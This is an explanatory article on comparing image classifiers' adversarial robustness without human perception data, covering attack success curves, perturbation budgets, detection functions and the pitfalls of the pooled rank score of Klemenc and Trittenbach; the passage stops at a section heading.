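# Ranking classifiers by adversarial vulnerability without human perception data

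## Adversarial examples, attack success curves and the missing human data

A classifier is a program that assigns each input one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "lorry" for a photograph. Most image classifiers today are neural networks, mathematical functions with many parameters that developers fit to labelled examples. An attacker can make these networks return a wrong label by changing an image so slightly that a person sees no difference, a weakness researchers have studied for more than a decade. Researchers call the changed image an adversarial example and the change an adversarial perturbation.

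This weakness matters when someone gains from a wrong label. Klemenc and Trittenbach (2023), in *Selecting Models based on the Risk of Damage Caused by Adversarial Attacks*, describe an upload filter that blocks copyright-protected pictures on a social media platform. An attacker alters a protected picture until the filter lets it through, while it still looks the same to people. To compare filters by this risk, an operator needs to know how much change each filter withstands and how much change people overlook. The operator can estimate the first by computer, but the second requires tests with people, which are often missing. Klemenc and Trittenbach propose ranking classifiers without such tests, using the average sensitivity of the compared classifiers in place of data on human perception.

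### The size of a perturbation

A computer stores an image as a list of numbers. CIFAR-10, the image set used for most of the figures in this field's robustness comparisons, contains 60,000 colour images in ten classes. Each image is 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, which makes 3,072 numbers between 0 and 255.

Perturbation size is the distance between the original image and its altered version under a stated metric. The L-infinity metric takes the largest change to any single value. The L2 metric takes the square root of the sum of the squared changes, which is ordinary straight-line distance. Suppose an attacker changes the values of a four-pixel grey image from 100, 150, 200 and 50 to 103, 150, 196 and 50. The changes are 3, 0, −4 and 0, so the L-infinity size is 4 and the L2 size is √(9 + 16) = 5. Researchers usually rescale pixel values to run from 0 to 1, which makes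 these sizes 4/255 and 5/255.

The choice of metric affects which changes count as large. If the attacker shifts all four pixels by 4, the L-infinity size stays at 4 but the L2 size rises to 8. Changing a single pixel by 8 gives the same L2 size but twice the L-infinity size. Neither metric comes from the study of eyesight. Zhang and Evans (2018) write in *Cost-Sensitive Robustness Against Adversarial Examples* that an adversarial example ought to be "visually indistinguishable" from a natural one. They say this depends on human perception, which is hard to define rigorously, so they limit the L-infinity size instead, as the most popular alternative. They add that distances of this family do not adequately measure how similar two images look.

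### From single attacks to a curve

An attack is a search for a perturbation that makes the classifier err. Many attacks use the gradient, which shows whether raising or lowering each pixel value would push the network towards a mistake. The fast gradient sign method takes one step, shifting every value by the same amount in the harmful direction. Projected gradient descent takes many smaller steps, and after each one it pulls back any value that has moved further than the attacker allows.

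Klemenc and Trittenbach combine several attacks. For each image and model, they run every attack in a chosen set and record the size of the smallest successful alteration, called the smallest found perturbation. If all attacks fail, this value is infinite. Their own experiment used 24 attacks, consisting of three methods with eight settings each. They keep the smallest alteration because they assume an attacker who cannot consult the viewers in advance and so bets that smaller changes are less conspicuous. A smaller successful perturbation may exist that none of the attacks found, and an infinite value does not prove that the image is safe.

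The attack success curve collects these sizes over a whole set of images. At each size t,

attack success at t = (number of images with a smallest found perturbation of t or less) ÷ (number of all images).

Take four images for which the attacks found the sizes 1/255, 3/255, 6/255 and infinity:

| Size t | Images fooled at size t or less | Attack success | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 of 4 | 0% | 100% |
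| 1/255 | 1 of 4 | 25% | 75% |
| 2/255 | 1 of 4 | 25% | 75% |
| 3/255 | 2 of 4 | 50% | 50% |
| 6/255 | 3 of 4 | 75% | 25% |
| 8/255 | 3 of 4 | 75% | 25% |

The curve rises by a quarter at each finite size and stays flat in between. A lower curve means a more robust model.

The literature has several names for this information. Robust accuracy, in the last column, is the share of images that the model still labels correctly under every attack up to the given size, so it equals one minus attack success. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) plots robust accuracy against size and calls the result the robustness-perturbation curve, which is the attack success curve flipped vertically. The "robustness curve" in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert, 2020) rises like the attack success curve, but its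 formal definition covers every perturbation that exists, whether or not an attack finds it. Exact calculation takes a great deal of computation or is infeasible for complex models, so Risse and colleagues also run attacks, which give a curve at or below the true one.

### Images that the model gets wrong without an attack

If the classifier already mislabels the original image, the smallest found perturbation is zero. Risse and colleagues likewise count such images as vulnerable, and Scionis and colleagues start their curve at the clean accuracy (the share of unaltered images that the model labels correctly). If a fifth image of this kind joins the four in the example, attack success starts at 20% and then climbs to 40%, 60% and 80%.

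Errors on unaltered images can account for a considerable share of an attack success curve. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) describes a CIFAR-10 network that correctly labelled 87.3% of unaltered test images, and 45.8% after projected gradient descent with 20 steps and a maximum L-infinity change of 8/255. Its attack success curve therefore starts at 12.7% and reaches 54.2% at 8/255, so nearly a quarter of the errors at that size were present without an attack. Comparing such curves partly compares ordinary accuracy, which is reasonable when assessing risk because an attacker can use an image the network already mislabels without making a change that someone might notice.

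Klemenc and Trittenbach do not settle how to count images that the model mislabels before any attack. Their formal definition treats an attack as successful when the model's label changes, even if the change corrects a wrong label, but their experiments compare the label with the true one. Their formula also gives an infinite size to any image that the attacks return unaltered. Read literally together with the experimental rule, it would give a mislabelled image that the attack left untouched an infinite size instead of zero, as if no attack could fool the model on it. This would make an inaccurate model look more robust. Anyone who recomputes their scores has to choose a convention for these images first.

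### Where the customary budgets come from

Most published comparisons report only one point of the curve, each model's robust accuracy at a fixed perturbation budget, which is the largest perturbation the attacker may use. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) is a public leaderboard of this kind, with evaluations of more than 120 models. Its budgets for CIFAR-10 are 8/255 under L-infinity and 0.5 under L2. For ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs, its L-infinity budget is 4/255.

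The size of adversarial perturbations has to be limited, because without a limit the models become indistinguishable. As Mądry and colleagues point out, an attacker who can change every pixel by more than half the range can turn any picture uniform grey, and no classifier can recover the label from that. But it is difficult to justify any particular limit.

Mądry and colleagues were early and influential users of 8/255 on CIFAR-10. They write that the allowed perturbations should capture perceptual similarity between images, and they leave richer notions of similarity to future research. In their main text, they give no reason for the figure 8 and report no test with viewers. Wong, Metzen and colleagues (2018) used the smaller budget of 2/255 in *Scaling provable adversarial defenses*, where they worked on mathematical guarantees that no perturbation within the budget can change the label.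 At 2/255, they lowered the best guaranteed limit on the error rate for CIFAR from 80% to 36.4%. Risse and colleagues list 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255 as the canonical values for CIFAR-10 and trace their form to 8-bit colour storage. They write that, to the best of their knowledge, nobody had given reasons for the choice.

They also counted how recent papers used such values. Of 22 publications on adversarial robustness from three large machine learning conferences in 2019 and 2020, 12 reported results for a single budget, five for a handful, and five examined budgets extensively. *SORA* (2026), which presents a fast method for training robust networks, still uses 8/255 for most of its image sets, as "similar to all previous works". It lowers the budget to 3/255 for one set of greyscale images so that the changes stay imperceptible and the true label stays the same. Klemenc and Trittenbach call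 8/255 "arbitrary but common", though they include it in their own experiment.

Imperceptibility and an unchanged label are different requirements, although authors often mention them together. Croce and colleagues rely only on the label. They take budgets from the literature on the understanding that the true label should stay the same for every image within the budget. This requirement permits noticeable changes, since a photograph of a cat still shows a cat when it is visibly grainy. For CIFAR-10, *Optimal Transport as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks* (2021) sets one limit at 16/255, above which a human can see the perturbation, and another at 30/255, above which a human no longer recognises the class. If these figures are about right, 8/255 is comfortably below what people notice. However, the paper supports them only with sample pictures, which do not measure how often an unsuspecting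 viewer would spot an alteration.

The two RobustBench budgets for CIFAR-10 cannot both match the limit of human perception, because each allows changes that the other rules out. Changing all 3,072 values by 8/255, the L-infinity budget, produces a change with an L2 size of about 1.74, more than three times the L2 budget of 0.5. The L2 budget allows a single colour value to change by half its full range, which is about sixteen times the L-infinity budget.

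A fixed budget can also influence how developers build their models. Risse and colleagues found that the curves of models for two simple image sets, MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (clothing), changed slope at about the budget for which the models had been optimised. They read this as a possible sign of overfitting, because a training method can push the point of failure just past the budget and earn a good score without making the model much safer. In 2017, Mądry and colleagues had already plotted a similar sharp drop in the accuracy of their MNIST network shortly beyond its training budget. Even without such tuning, the ranking of two models can reverse when the budget changes.

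### What is missing

Risk assessments use the perturbation budget in place of a human viewer, assuming that people would notice every perturbation larger than the budget and none within it. Klemenc and Trittenbach call this "a stark simplification" and report from practical experience that a suitable threshold is hard to find and may not exist.

The direct remedy is to show altered images to people, which is slow. A viewer has to inspect each successful perturbation, and because the perturbations depend on the model and the attacks, each new model or attack produces new pictures to inspect. Klemenc and Trittenbach's experiment, with four models and 200 images, would produce up to 800 pictures. A leaderboard of 120 models on the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10 would produce up to 1.2 million. Sampling would reduce these numbers, but a test with people would still be a separate study with its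 own participants and design, and Klemenc and Trittenbach observe that this is often beyond the scope of an academic benchmark. Benchmark designers may not even know roughly how large a perturbation has to be before people notice it.

People who run leaderboards still want a ranking, since the purpose of a leaderboard is to order models. So do companies that must choose a model for a sensitive use and account for the risk. Klemenc and Trittenbach cite the EU AI Act, then still a proposal, and safety standards for autonomous vehicles as rules that require an assessment of adversarial risk. They found too little technical guidance on how to carry one out. The Act has since become law. Its duties on high-risk systems have been postponed to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026).

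## The detection function and the probability of damage

Klemenc and Trittenbach define the risk of operating a model as an expected loss:

operational risk = probability of damage × cost of damage.

They treat the cost as the same whichever system the operator uses. Two models then differ in risk only through the probability of damage, so ranking models by risk means ranking them by this probability.

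Schwerdtner, Greßner and colleagues (2020) presented an earlier framework from the same company, neurocat in Berlin, in *Risk Assessment for Machine Learning Models*. They defined risk as expected loss, following statistical decision theory, and used a loss function to weight each error by its severity. For a self-driving car, for example, missing a pedestrian on a drivable surface is worse than missing one elsewhere. They estimated the expected loss by averaging over sampled images and perturbations, but their formula has no term for whether anyone notices a perturbation. Klemenc and Trittenbach add this term but do not weight errors by severity.

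The probability of damage is the joint probability that an attack fools the model and goes unnoticed:

probability of damage = P(the attack succeeds) × P(it goes unnoticed, given that it succeeds).

If attacks fool an upload filter on 75% of images and people overlook 60% of those alterations, the probability of damage is the product, 45%. Klemenc and Trittenbach label the second factor in their equation "Probability of Detection", although it is the probability of escaping detection.

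This definition presupposes that an attack does no damage once someone notices it. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, had already suggested using the probability that people can tell an altered image from the original, instead of strictly requiring that nobody can. But they also describe attackers who don't need to hide the alteration from people. Someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match has to get past an automated copyright check, but the audience will accept a cropped picture or a recording of a television screen. Klemenc and Trittenbach's own example, an upload filter for copyright-protected pictures, is similar. The probability of damage suits such a filter if a moderator or rights holder would spot the alteration and have the picture removed. It understates the risk if everyone who sees the picture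 is content with it.

### Simulating the attacker

An operator can estimate the probability of damage by simulating an attacker. Random perturbations are unsuitable because real attackers use efficient search methods and succeed far more often than chance. Klemenc and Trittenbach therefore specify an attack strategy. The operator first collects images that an attacker would want to alter, such as protected pictures that the filter currently recognises, and then lists the attacks this attacker could use. Someone who sees only the filter's decisions cannot run attacks that need its gradients, and limited computing power may rule out others. The operator then runs the remaining attacks to obtain the smallest perturbation found for each image.

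The attacker uses perturbation size as a proxy for being noticed only because the viewers' reactions are unknown. An attacker who knew them could optimise directly for escaping notice instead of minimising size. The operator has to treat the smallest successful perturbation as the worst case, but it is the worst case only if size, under the chosen metric, corresponds well to what people notice. Klemenc and Trittenbach acknowledge an active debate about which metrics meet that condition.

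The most direct way to estimate the probability of damage is to show the selected alterations to people. Suppose the attacks succeed on three of four images and a viewer overlooks two of the three alterations. The estimated probability of damage is 2/4, or 50%. The denominator is four because the image on which the attack failed still counts.

This method needs no theory of perception, but it requires new tests with people for every model and set of attacks. In *SCOOTER*, Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025) designed an online study for attacks with no limit on perturbation size, such as recolouring parts of an image. Each participant spends about 18 minutes rating 106 images: 50 originals, 50 altered images and six attention checks. A study needs 50 usable participants and costs about £215, including payments to people whose answers the researchers discard. To get 50 usable participants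 in each of their last three experiments, they had to invite 85, 102 and 90 people. Each study covers one attack on one model, so testing the four models in Klemenc and Trittenbach's experiment against one attack would cost about £860, and testing a leaderboard of 120 models about £25,800. A company choosing between two or three models could afford this, but a leaderboard's operators would have to pay again whenever someone published a stronger attack.

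### The detection function

Klemenc and Trittenbach avoid repeated testing by learning once how the chance that a perturbation goes unnoticed depends on its size, then applying that relationship to many images and models. They first consider a function that predicts from size alone whether a person will overlook a particular perturbation. In general, no such function exists, because a viewer may notice a change of 4/255 in a clear sky and overlook a change of the same size in gravel.

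The probability of damage is an average, however, so it is enough to know how often people overlook alterations of each size. The detection function Ψ gives this proportion:

Ψ(t) = P(a successful perturbation goes unnoticed, given that its size is t).

If people overlook 73 of every 100 alterations of size 3/255, then Ψ(3/255) = 0.73.

The name "detection function" is misleading, since a high value of Ψ means that detection is unlikely. If larger changes are easier to notice, Ψ must fall or stay level as the size of the change increases. Klemenc and Trittenbach write in one place that the function can be restricted to "monotonic non-decreasing" shapes, which would be correct for the probability of noticing a change. All their formulas use the probability that a change goes unnoticed, so this mistake does not affect their results. But anyone who followed that sentence when fitting Ψ would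 treat the largest, most noticeable changes as the most dangerous.

### Calculating the probability of damage

With Ψ in hand, the operator looks up its value for each image's smallest found perturbation and takes the mean. Images on which all attacks failed count as zero. For n images with smallest found perturbations d₁ to dₙ,

estimated probability of damage = (Ψ(d₁) + Ψ(d₂) + … + Ψ(dₙ)) ÷ n, with Ψ(∞) = 0.

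Take again the four images with smallest found perturbations of 1/255, 3/255, 6/255 and infinity, together with an invented detection function:

| Smallest found perturbation | Ψ at this size |
|---|---|
| 1/255 | 0.95 |
| 3/255 | 0.73 |
| 6/255 | 0.12 |
| infinity | 0 |

The values sum to 1.80, and dividing by four gives 0.45. The two-factor formula gives the same result because the attacks succeed on 75% of the images and Ψ averages 60% over the three successes.

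The proof consists of sorting images by size. Let D be the smallest found perturbation of a randomly chosen image. Among the images with D = t, a share Ψ(t) leads to damage, by the definition of Ψ. Adding up over all finite sizes gives

probability of damage = sum over t of P(D = t) × Ψ(t),

which is the average of Ψ(D). Images with infinite D add nothing, because there is no successful attack to overlook. When sizes vary continuously, an integral replaces the sum. Klemenc and Trittenbach write it as the integral of Ψ with respect to the attack success curve, which means that each size counts in proportion to how much the curve rises there. In the example, the curve rises by a quarter at each of the three finite sizes.

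This calculation also covers images that the model mislabels without an attack, if the operator records their alteration size as zero. Such an image has no alteration for a viewer to notice, so Ψ(0) should be 1 and the image counts in full.

Klemenc and Trittenbach prove that the estimate is unbiased and consistent. Unbiased means that estimates from many random samples of images would average out at the true probability of damage. Consistent means that the estimate approaches that probability as the sample grows. Both properties follow because the estimate is an ordinary sample mean, but they concern only the error from sampling images. They assume that Ψ is known and correct, and the true probability is the one for the chosen set of attacks. Suppose real viewers overlook alterations 10 percentage points less often than Ψ predicts at every size. If the attacks succeed on 75% of images, the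 estimate will be 7.5 points too high on average, however many images the operator adds.

### One function for all models in an application

The argument so far requires no assumptions about human perception. Ψ can have any shape, as long as it describes the alterations that these attacks produce on this model. But Ψ could differ from model to model, and the operator would then still have to test each model with people.

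To avoid this, Klemenc and Trittenbach assume that a perturbation's size statistically determines its chance of going unnoticed. For perturbations of the same size, that chance should not depend on which model they fool. All models in an application can then share one function, but each application needs its own. In their example, an operator fits one function for a filter that detects copyright-protected portraits and another for a filter that detects violent pictures. The operator can reuse each function for new versions of the same filter.

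The assumption can hold even if people notice a change of 3/255 more easily in a sky than in gravel, as long as each model's alterations of that size contain a similar mixture of the two. It fails if one model tends to err at 3/255 on smooth images and another on textured ones, because viewers would then notice the first model's alterations more often. It can also fail if attacks produce different patterns of change on different models. The pattern can greatly affect how often people notice an alteration. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) describes a test in which people flagged 84% of one attack's images but only about 30% of another's, although both attacks had the same perturbation budget.

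### Fitting the function to human data

If an operator can test people, fitting Ψ is a standard statistical task. The operator shows them successful alterations of various sizes and records for each whether the viewer noticed it. Logistic regression then fits an S-shaped curve to these yes-or-no answers. For a detection function, the curve can take the form

Ψ(t) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^((t − m)/s)),

where m is the size that half of the viewers overlook and s controls how gradually the curve falls. The invented values in the table above come from this formula with m = 4/255 and s = 1/255.

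Klemenc and Trittenbach sketch such a fit in an appendix with 30 samples but do not describe a test with viewers. They also mention Bayesian estimation, which would combine the answers with prior assumptions about the curve. Thirty answers are enough to draw a curve, but the curve would be uncertain. Even if all 30 concerned alterations of a single size and half the viewers noticed them, the 95% margin of error would be about 18 percentage points either way.

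Researchers who study perception have long used similar curves, which they call psychometric functions. *Learning to Observe* (2019) gives a common form:

P(noticing) = γ + (1 − γ) × f(t).

Here f is an S-shaped curve that rises with the strength of the stimulus, and γ is the guess rate, the share of answers that people get right by chance. The whole function is usually also written Ψ, but it rises where Klemenc and Trittenbach's Ψ falls, so an operator who borrows such a curve must subtract it from one. To reduce the number of trials, experimenters often choose each new stimulus based on earlier answers, concentrating on strengths near the threshold.

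*Performance metrics for an application-driven selection and optimization of psychophysical sampling procedures* gives a fuller version that adds a lapse rate for errors unrelated to the stimulus, such as when a viewer looks away. Lapses affect the probability of damage because they keep Ψ above zero. If viewers miss 2% of even the most obvious alterations, every image on which an attack succeeds contributes at least 0.02 to the sum.

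*Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) includes roughly the right kind of data for photographs of birds, from a survey of 330 people recruited online. Each person judged ten photographs in five versions: the original and alterations with budgets of 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. The researchers made the alterations by attacking one of two neural networks, and each participant saw alterations made against only one of them. Participants did poorly on the small perturbations, but they recognised most of the alterations at 4/255 and more than 80% at 8/255. A detection function fitted to these answers would therefore lie below 0.5 at 4/255 and below 0.2 at 8/255.

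An operator could not use this function unchanged to assess an upload filter. The participants had seen examples of altered images and knew they were looking for more. Users of a social media platform have no such warning and probably overlook more, so the survey likely underestimates Ψ for them. The survey also used fixed budgets, while Ψ describes the smallest successful alterations. If 1/255 is enough to fool the network on a photograph, an attacker who follows Klemenc and Trittenbach's strategy would never send the version altered by 8/255. People might react differently to the photographs for which an attacker needs 8/255.

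When nobody can collect answers from people, Klemenc and Trittenbach replace Ψ with the average detection function, which they build from the attack success curves of the models being compared.

### The detector as a random threshold

The same probability has a second reading that makes models easier to compare. Imagine that whenever someone views an altered image, there is a size T at which this viewer begins to notice the alteration. The viewer overlooks every perturbation smaller than T and notices every perturbation of size T or more. This detection threshold varies with the person and the image, and also with circumstances such as the screen, so T is a random quantity. The share of viewings in which a perturbation of size t goes unnoticed is then

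Ψ(t) = P(T > t).

Any falling curve of the kind fitted above describes a distribution of thresholds in this way. In the logistic formula, m is the median threshold and s measures how widely the thresholds spread. If lapses keep the curve above zero at all sizes, T is infinite in some viewings, meaning the viewer would not notice any change, however large.

Damage occurs when the smallest found perturbation is below the threshold, so

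probability of damage = P(D < T).

The earlier calculation fixed the size D and asked how often the threshold lies above it, which gave the average of Ψ(D). One can equally fix the threshold and ask how often D lies below it. That share is the height of the attack success curve at T, or just below T if some perturbations have exactly the threshold size. Averaging over all thresholds gives

probability of damage = average height of the attack success curve over the distribution of T.

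Both calculations count the same pairs of images and thresholds, but in different orders. They agree only if the threshold is independent of the perturbation size the attacker needs. This is another form of the assumption about size and detectability, and it fails if, for example, people notice changes most easily in the images that need large perturbations.

Suppose there are only two possible thresholds, 2/255 and 5/255, and two filters tested on four images each. Filter A has the familiar smallest found perturbations of 1/255, 3/255, 6/255 and infinity. Filter B withstands slightly larger changes on its weakest images, with 4/255, 4/255, 4/255 and infinity. A viewer with the low threshold overlooks one successful attack on A and none on B. A viewer with the high threshold overlooks two on A and three on B. The probability of damage depends on how common the two thresholds are:

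| Share of viewings with the high threshold | Filter A | Filter B |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 25% | 0% |
| 30% | 32.5% | 22.5% |
| 50% | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| 70% | 42.5% | 52.5% |
| 100% | 50% | 75% |

The detection function gives the same figures. With a 70% share, Ψ is 1 at 1/255, 0.7 at 3/255 and 4/255, and 0 at 6/255. The mean is (1 + 0.7 + 0 + 0) ÷ 4 = 42.5% for filter A and (0.7 + 0.7 + 0.7 + 0) ÷ 4 = 52.5% for filter B.

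Filter B is safer if fewer than half of the viewings have the high threshold, and filter A is safer if more than half do. The number of viewers can therefore change which filter is safer, even if people's thresholds stay the same. Suppose 70% of people have the high threshold, but three people look at each picture and any one of them can stop the attack by noticing it. The outcome then depends on the lowest of the three thresholds. If the thresholds are independent, all three are high in only 0.7³, or about 34%, of cases. The probability of damage falls to about 34% for filter A and 26% for filter B, so the operator should now choose B.

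## What the pooled score measures and how the choice of models changes it

A model's pooled score is its probability of damage calculated with the average detection function, which is one minus the mean of the compared models' attack success curves. A lower score is better. Klemenc and Trittenbach offer it as a "relative comparison of the operational risk". Although they do not say so, the score is the chance that the smallest perturbation found for a random input to this model is smaller than the one found for another random input to a model picked at random from the compared set.

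### The score as a random draw

The mean of the attack success curves at size t is the share of all smallest found perturbations, across every image and compared model, that are no larger than t. The average detection function is one minus this mean, or the share that are larger than t. Klemenc and Trittenbach's experiment with four CIFAR-10 networks and 200 images produced 800 such perturbations, one per image and network. About 446 were no larger than 8/255, so the average detection function at 8/255 is about 354/800, or 0.44.

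To get a model's pooled score, the operator looks up this share for each of the model's images and takes the mean. Picking one of the model's images at random and asking how often a random entry from the full list exceeds its size gives the same number:

pooled score = P(D < T).

Here D is drawn at random from the smallest perturbations found for the model, and T is drawn independently at random from the compared set. An infinite D adds nothing to the score, because no entry in the set exceeds it.

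With human data, T in this formula was a viewer's detection threshold. The average detection function instead uses the perturbation sizes at which the compared models fail. Using it means assuming that people's thresholds have the same distribution as those sizes.

A small example makes the calculation concrete. Model A has smallest found perturbations of 1, 4, 8 and 9 on four images, in units of 1/255, and model B has 3, 5, 6 and 7. Together they form a list of eight sizes:

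| Size | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | A | B | A | B | B | B | A | A |
| Larger sizes in the list | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

A's counts in the last row are 7, 5, 1 and 0, which sum to 13. There are 4 × 8 = 32 possible draws, so A's pooled score is 13/32, or 0.406. B's counts sum to 15, so its score is 15/32, or 0.469, and A ranks ahead of B.

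### A mean rank

Without ties, the number of sizes larger than a given size is the length of the list minus that size's rank. The pooled score is therefore 1 − (the model's mean rank)/(the length of the list). A's sizes have ranks 1, 3, 7 and 8, with a mean of 4.75, so its score is again 1 − 4.75/8 = 0.406.

Statisticians have long used this quantity, now usually called the relative effect. Brunner, Konietschke and colleagues (2016) recount in *Rank-Based Procedures in Factorial Designs* that Mann and Whitney in 1947 measured how far two groups overlap by the chance that a random observation from one is smaller than a random observation from the other. In 1952, Kruskal and Wallis extended the idea to several groups by comparing each with all the observations pooled. Brunner, Bathke and Konietschke cover the methods in a book, *Rank and Pseudo-Rank Procedures for Independent Observations in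 Factorial Designs*. Konietschke, Pauly and colleagues (2023), in *rankFD*, list other names for the two-group version, including "stochastic superiority" and "probabilistic index".

The relative effect counts a tie as half, whereas Klemenc and Trittenbach's formula counts it as nothing. It also rises as observations get larger, so a robust model has a high relative effect and a low pooled score. The exact relationship is

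pooled score = 1 − relative effect − half the chance of a tie.

In 1958, Bross described the ridit, a measure closely related to the pooled score that compares each group with a reference group. *Ridit Analysis and Its Use* explains a group's mean ridit as the chance that a random member of the group scores higher than a random member of the reference group. That reference group can be separate from the groups under study, whereas the pooled score uses the compared models themselves as the reference group. This causes most of the pooled score's peculiarities.

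### Why the scores average about one half

The average pooled score of all compared models does not depend on how robust they are. It is the chance that one random draw from the compared set is smaller than another. Either draw is equally likely to be the smaller, so this chance is one half minus half the chance of a tie. In Klemenc and Trittenbach's experiment, three networks trained to resist attacks, called Carmon-Semi, Rice-Overfit and Engstrom-Robust, scored 0.33, 0.43 and 0.44. The fourth, called the Baseline and trained without special attention to robustness, scored 0.76. The four scores average 0.49.

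A pooled score therefore measures vulnerability relative to the networks in the pool, not the absolute probability of damage. Carmon-Semi, the best of the four networks, has a score of 0.33, but an operator cannot multiply 0.33 by the cost of damage to get an expected loss. Every score would stay the same if developers made all four networks withstand changes ten times as large, or if a new attack fooled all four with changes a tenth as large.

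The average can fall well below one half if attacks often fail, because a failed attack has infinite size and two infinite sizes tie. Suppose attacks limited to a modest size fail on 60% of images across the compared set. Two random draws are then both infinite 36% of the time, and the scores average 0.32 even if there are no other ties. This matters little for the published four, since Klemenc and Trittenbach report that attacks of unlimited size succeed on all images for every model.

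The number of models also limits how extreme a score can be, because each model is compared with a group that includes itself. With J models and no ties, the pooled score in large samples lies between 1/(2J) and 1 − 1/(2J), the same bounds that Brunner and colleagues give for the relative effect. With two models, the best possible score is 0.25 and the worst is 0.75, even if one model withstands more than the other in every comparison. With four models, the limits are 0.125 and 0.875. The Baseline has a score of 0.76, but this includes its comparison with itself, which contributes about one half. When it is compared only with the other three networks, its perturbations are smaller in about 85% of draws.

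### Scale, distance and images

Ranks depend only on order, so they stay the same under any strictly increasing transformation of the data (Brunner, Konietschke and colleagues, 2018, *Ranks and Pseudo-Ranks*). Pooled scores share this property, so an operator can measure perturbation size as a fraction of the pixel range, in steps of 1/255 or on a logarithmic scale and get identical results. This is useful when nobody knows how noticeability grows with size. If models are ranked by average perturbation size instead, switching to a logarithmic scale can change their order.

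Switching from the L-infinity metric to L2 can change which of two perturbations is larger. For example, changing a single value of a CIFAR-10 image by 50/255 is a larger perturbation than changing every value by 2/255 under L-infinity, but a smaller one under L2. The switch can also change which successful perturbation the attacker selects, so the operator has to search again for the smallest perturbations before recalculating the scores.

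Because the pooled score uses only the order of the sizes, the distance between two sizes has no direct effect on it. Suppose one model withstands changes just below 4/255 on each of four images, and another withstands 3/255 on three of them and 30/255 on the fourth. The second model has the larger average size, but the pooled score ranks the first higher because its sizes are larger in 12 of the 16 possible pairings. Changing the 30/255 to 100/255 would not alter the score. Ismail-Fawaz, Dempster and colleagues (2023), in *An Approach to Multiple Comparison Benchmark Evaluations that is Stable Under Manipulation*, criticise mean ranks for this reason, noting that many users would accept frequent small losses in exchange for an occasional large gain.

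The difference between perturbation sizes of 9/255 and 30/255 affects the probability of damage only to the extent that some viewers overlook the smaller change and notice the larger. The pooled score estimates the share of such viewers as the share of the compared models that fail at sizes between the two. A narrow gap in which many models fail therefore counts for more than a wide gap in which few do.

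The pooled score also doesn't depend on which image each size belongs to. Suppose model P withstands changes of size 2, 3, 4 and 1 on the first to fourth images, and model Q withstands 1, 2, 3 and 4. P withstands larger changes on three of the four images, but both models have the same set of sizes and so the same pooled score. This is correct if a viewer's threshold for noticing a change is unrelated to the image, because P and Q then fail equally often at every threshold. In that case, counting the images on which each model does better would wrongly rank P higher. But if people notice changes more easily in some images than in others, it matters which size goes with which image, and the pooled score loses that information.

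### How a third model can reverse two others

A draw from the compared set is a draw from one of its models, each with the same probability. The pooled score is therefore the mean of a model's pairwise results:

pooled score of A = average, over all models K in the compared set, of P(size for A < size for K).

K includes A itself. The Borda count, a voting method, works in a similar way. Each voter ranks the candidates, and a candidate gets a point for every rival ranked lower, so its total adds up the results of all its pairwise contests. A well-known weakness is that a third candidate can change the order of two others even if no voter changes their mind about those two.

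The pooled score has the same weakness. Suppose someone adds a model C to the example, with smallest found perturbations of 1.5, 2.0, 2.2 and 2.5. Each pair of models has 16 possible pairings of sizes. The table counts the pairings in which the model in the row has the smaller size, which is the worse result:

| Model | Against A | Against B | Against C | Total out of 48 | Pooled score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
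| A | 6 | 7 | 4 | 17 | 0.354 |
| B | 9 | 6 | 0 | 15 | 0.313 |
| C | 12 | 16 | 6 | 34 | 0.708 |

B now ranks ahead of A, even though A still does better in 9 of the 16 comparisons between them. This is because A has one very vulnerable image, whose size of 1 is smaller than all four of C's sizes, and B has no image with a size below all of C's.

Including C adds four assumed viewer detection thresholds between 1.5/255 and 2.5/255, which raises the share of thresholds in this range from zero to a third. A viewer with such a threshold overlooks the attack on A's weakest image but notices every attack on B. Including C is therefore equivalent to assuming that many viewers are sharp-eyed, even though C contains no information about human eyesight.

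A very robust C would not have changed the order of A and B. If C had sizes of 10, 11, 12 and 13, a viewer with any of these thresholds would overlook every attack on A and B. Both totals would rise by 16, to 29 and 31 out of 48, and A would stay ahead. An added model can reverse the order of two others only if some of its sizes fall where their attack success curves differ, and those sizes favour the model that is behind. It cannot do so if one of the two dominates the other, meaning that its curve is at or below the other's at every size.

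### Reversals in published comparisons

Researchers have documented this problem in benchmark comparisons, which usually rank programs on each dataset and then average the ranks. Ismail-Fawaz and colleagues compared programs that classify time series, such as sensor readings, on 108 datasets. One program, DrCIF, had a worse mean rank than another, InceptionTime. When they replaced a third program with a different one, DrCIF moved ahead of InceptionTime, and the difference between the two became statistically significant.

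Benavoli, Corani and Mangili (2015), in *Should we really use post-hoc tests based on mean-ranks?*, found similar instability in a common significance test. They took the accuracies of seven classifiers on 54 datasets and tested whether two of them, naive Bayes and hidden naive Bayes, differed significantly. The result depended on which other classifiers were included. When they added two of the other five, the test found a significant difference for seven of the ten possible choices. In an artificial example, two classifiers each did better on half of 20 datasets by the same margin. They were equal when compared alone, but the test found a significant difference between them after three more classifiers were added.

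These studies rank within each dataset, whereas the pooled score ranks all images together, so their figures do not show how often pooled scores reverse. But reversals have the same cause in both kinds of ranking, and both can be manipulated. Ismail-Fawaz and colleagues simulated weakened variants of two programs and showed that swapping one variant for the other changed the order of the originals. B's developer could do something similar with the pooled score by replacing C with a variant of B that withstands only 40% as much on each image. The variant's sizes would be 1.2, 2.0, 2.4 and 2.8, which all lie between A's weakest image and B's, so B would again come out ahead. This can also happen unintentionally, because developers routinely publish a new method alongside simpler versions of it to show what each component contributes.

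### The Baseline's effect on the CIFAR-10 comparison

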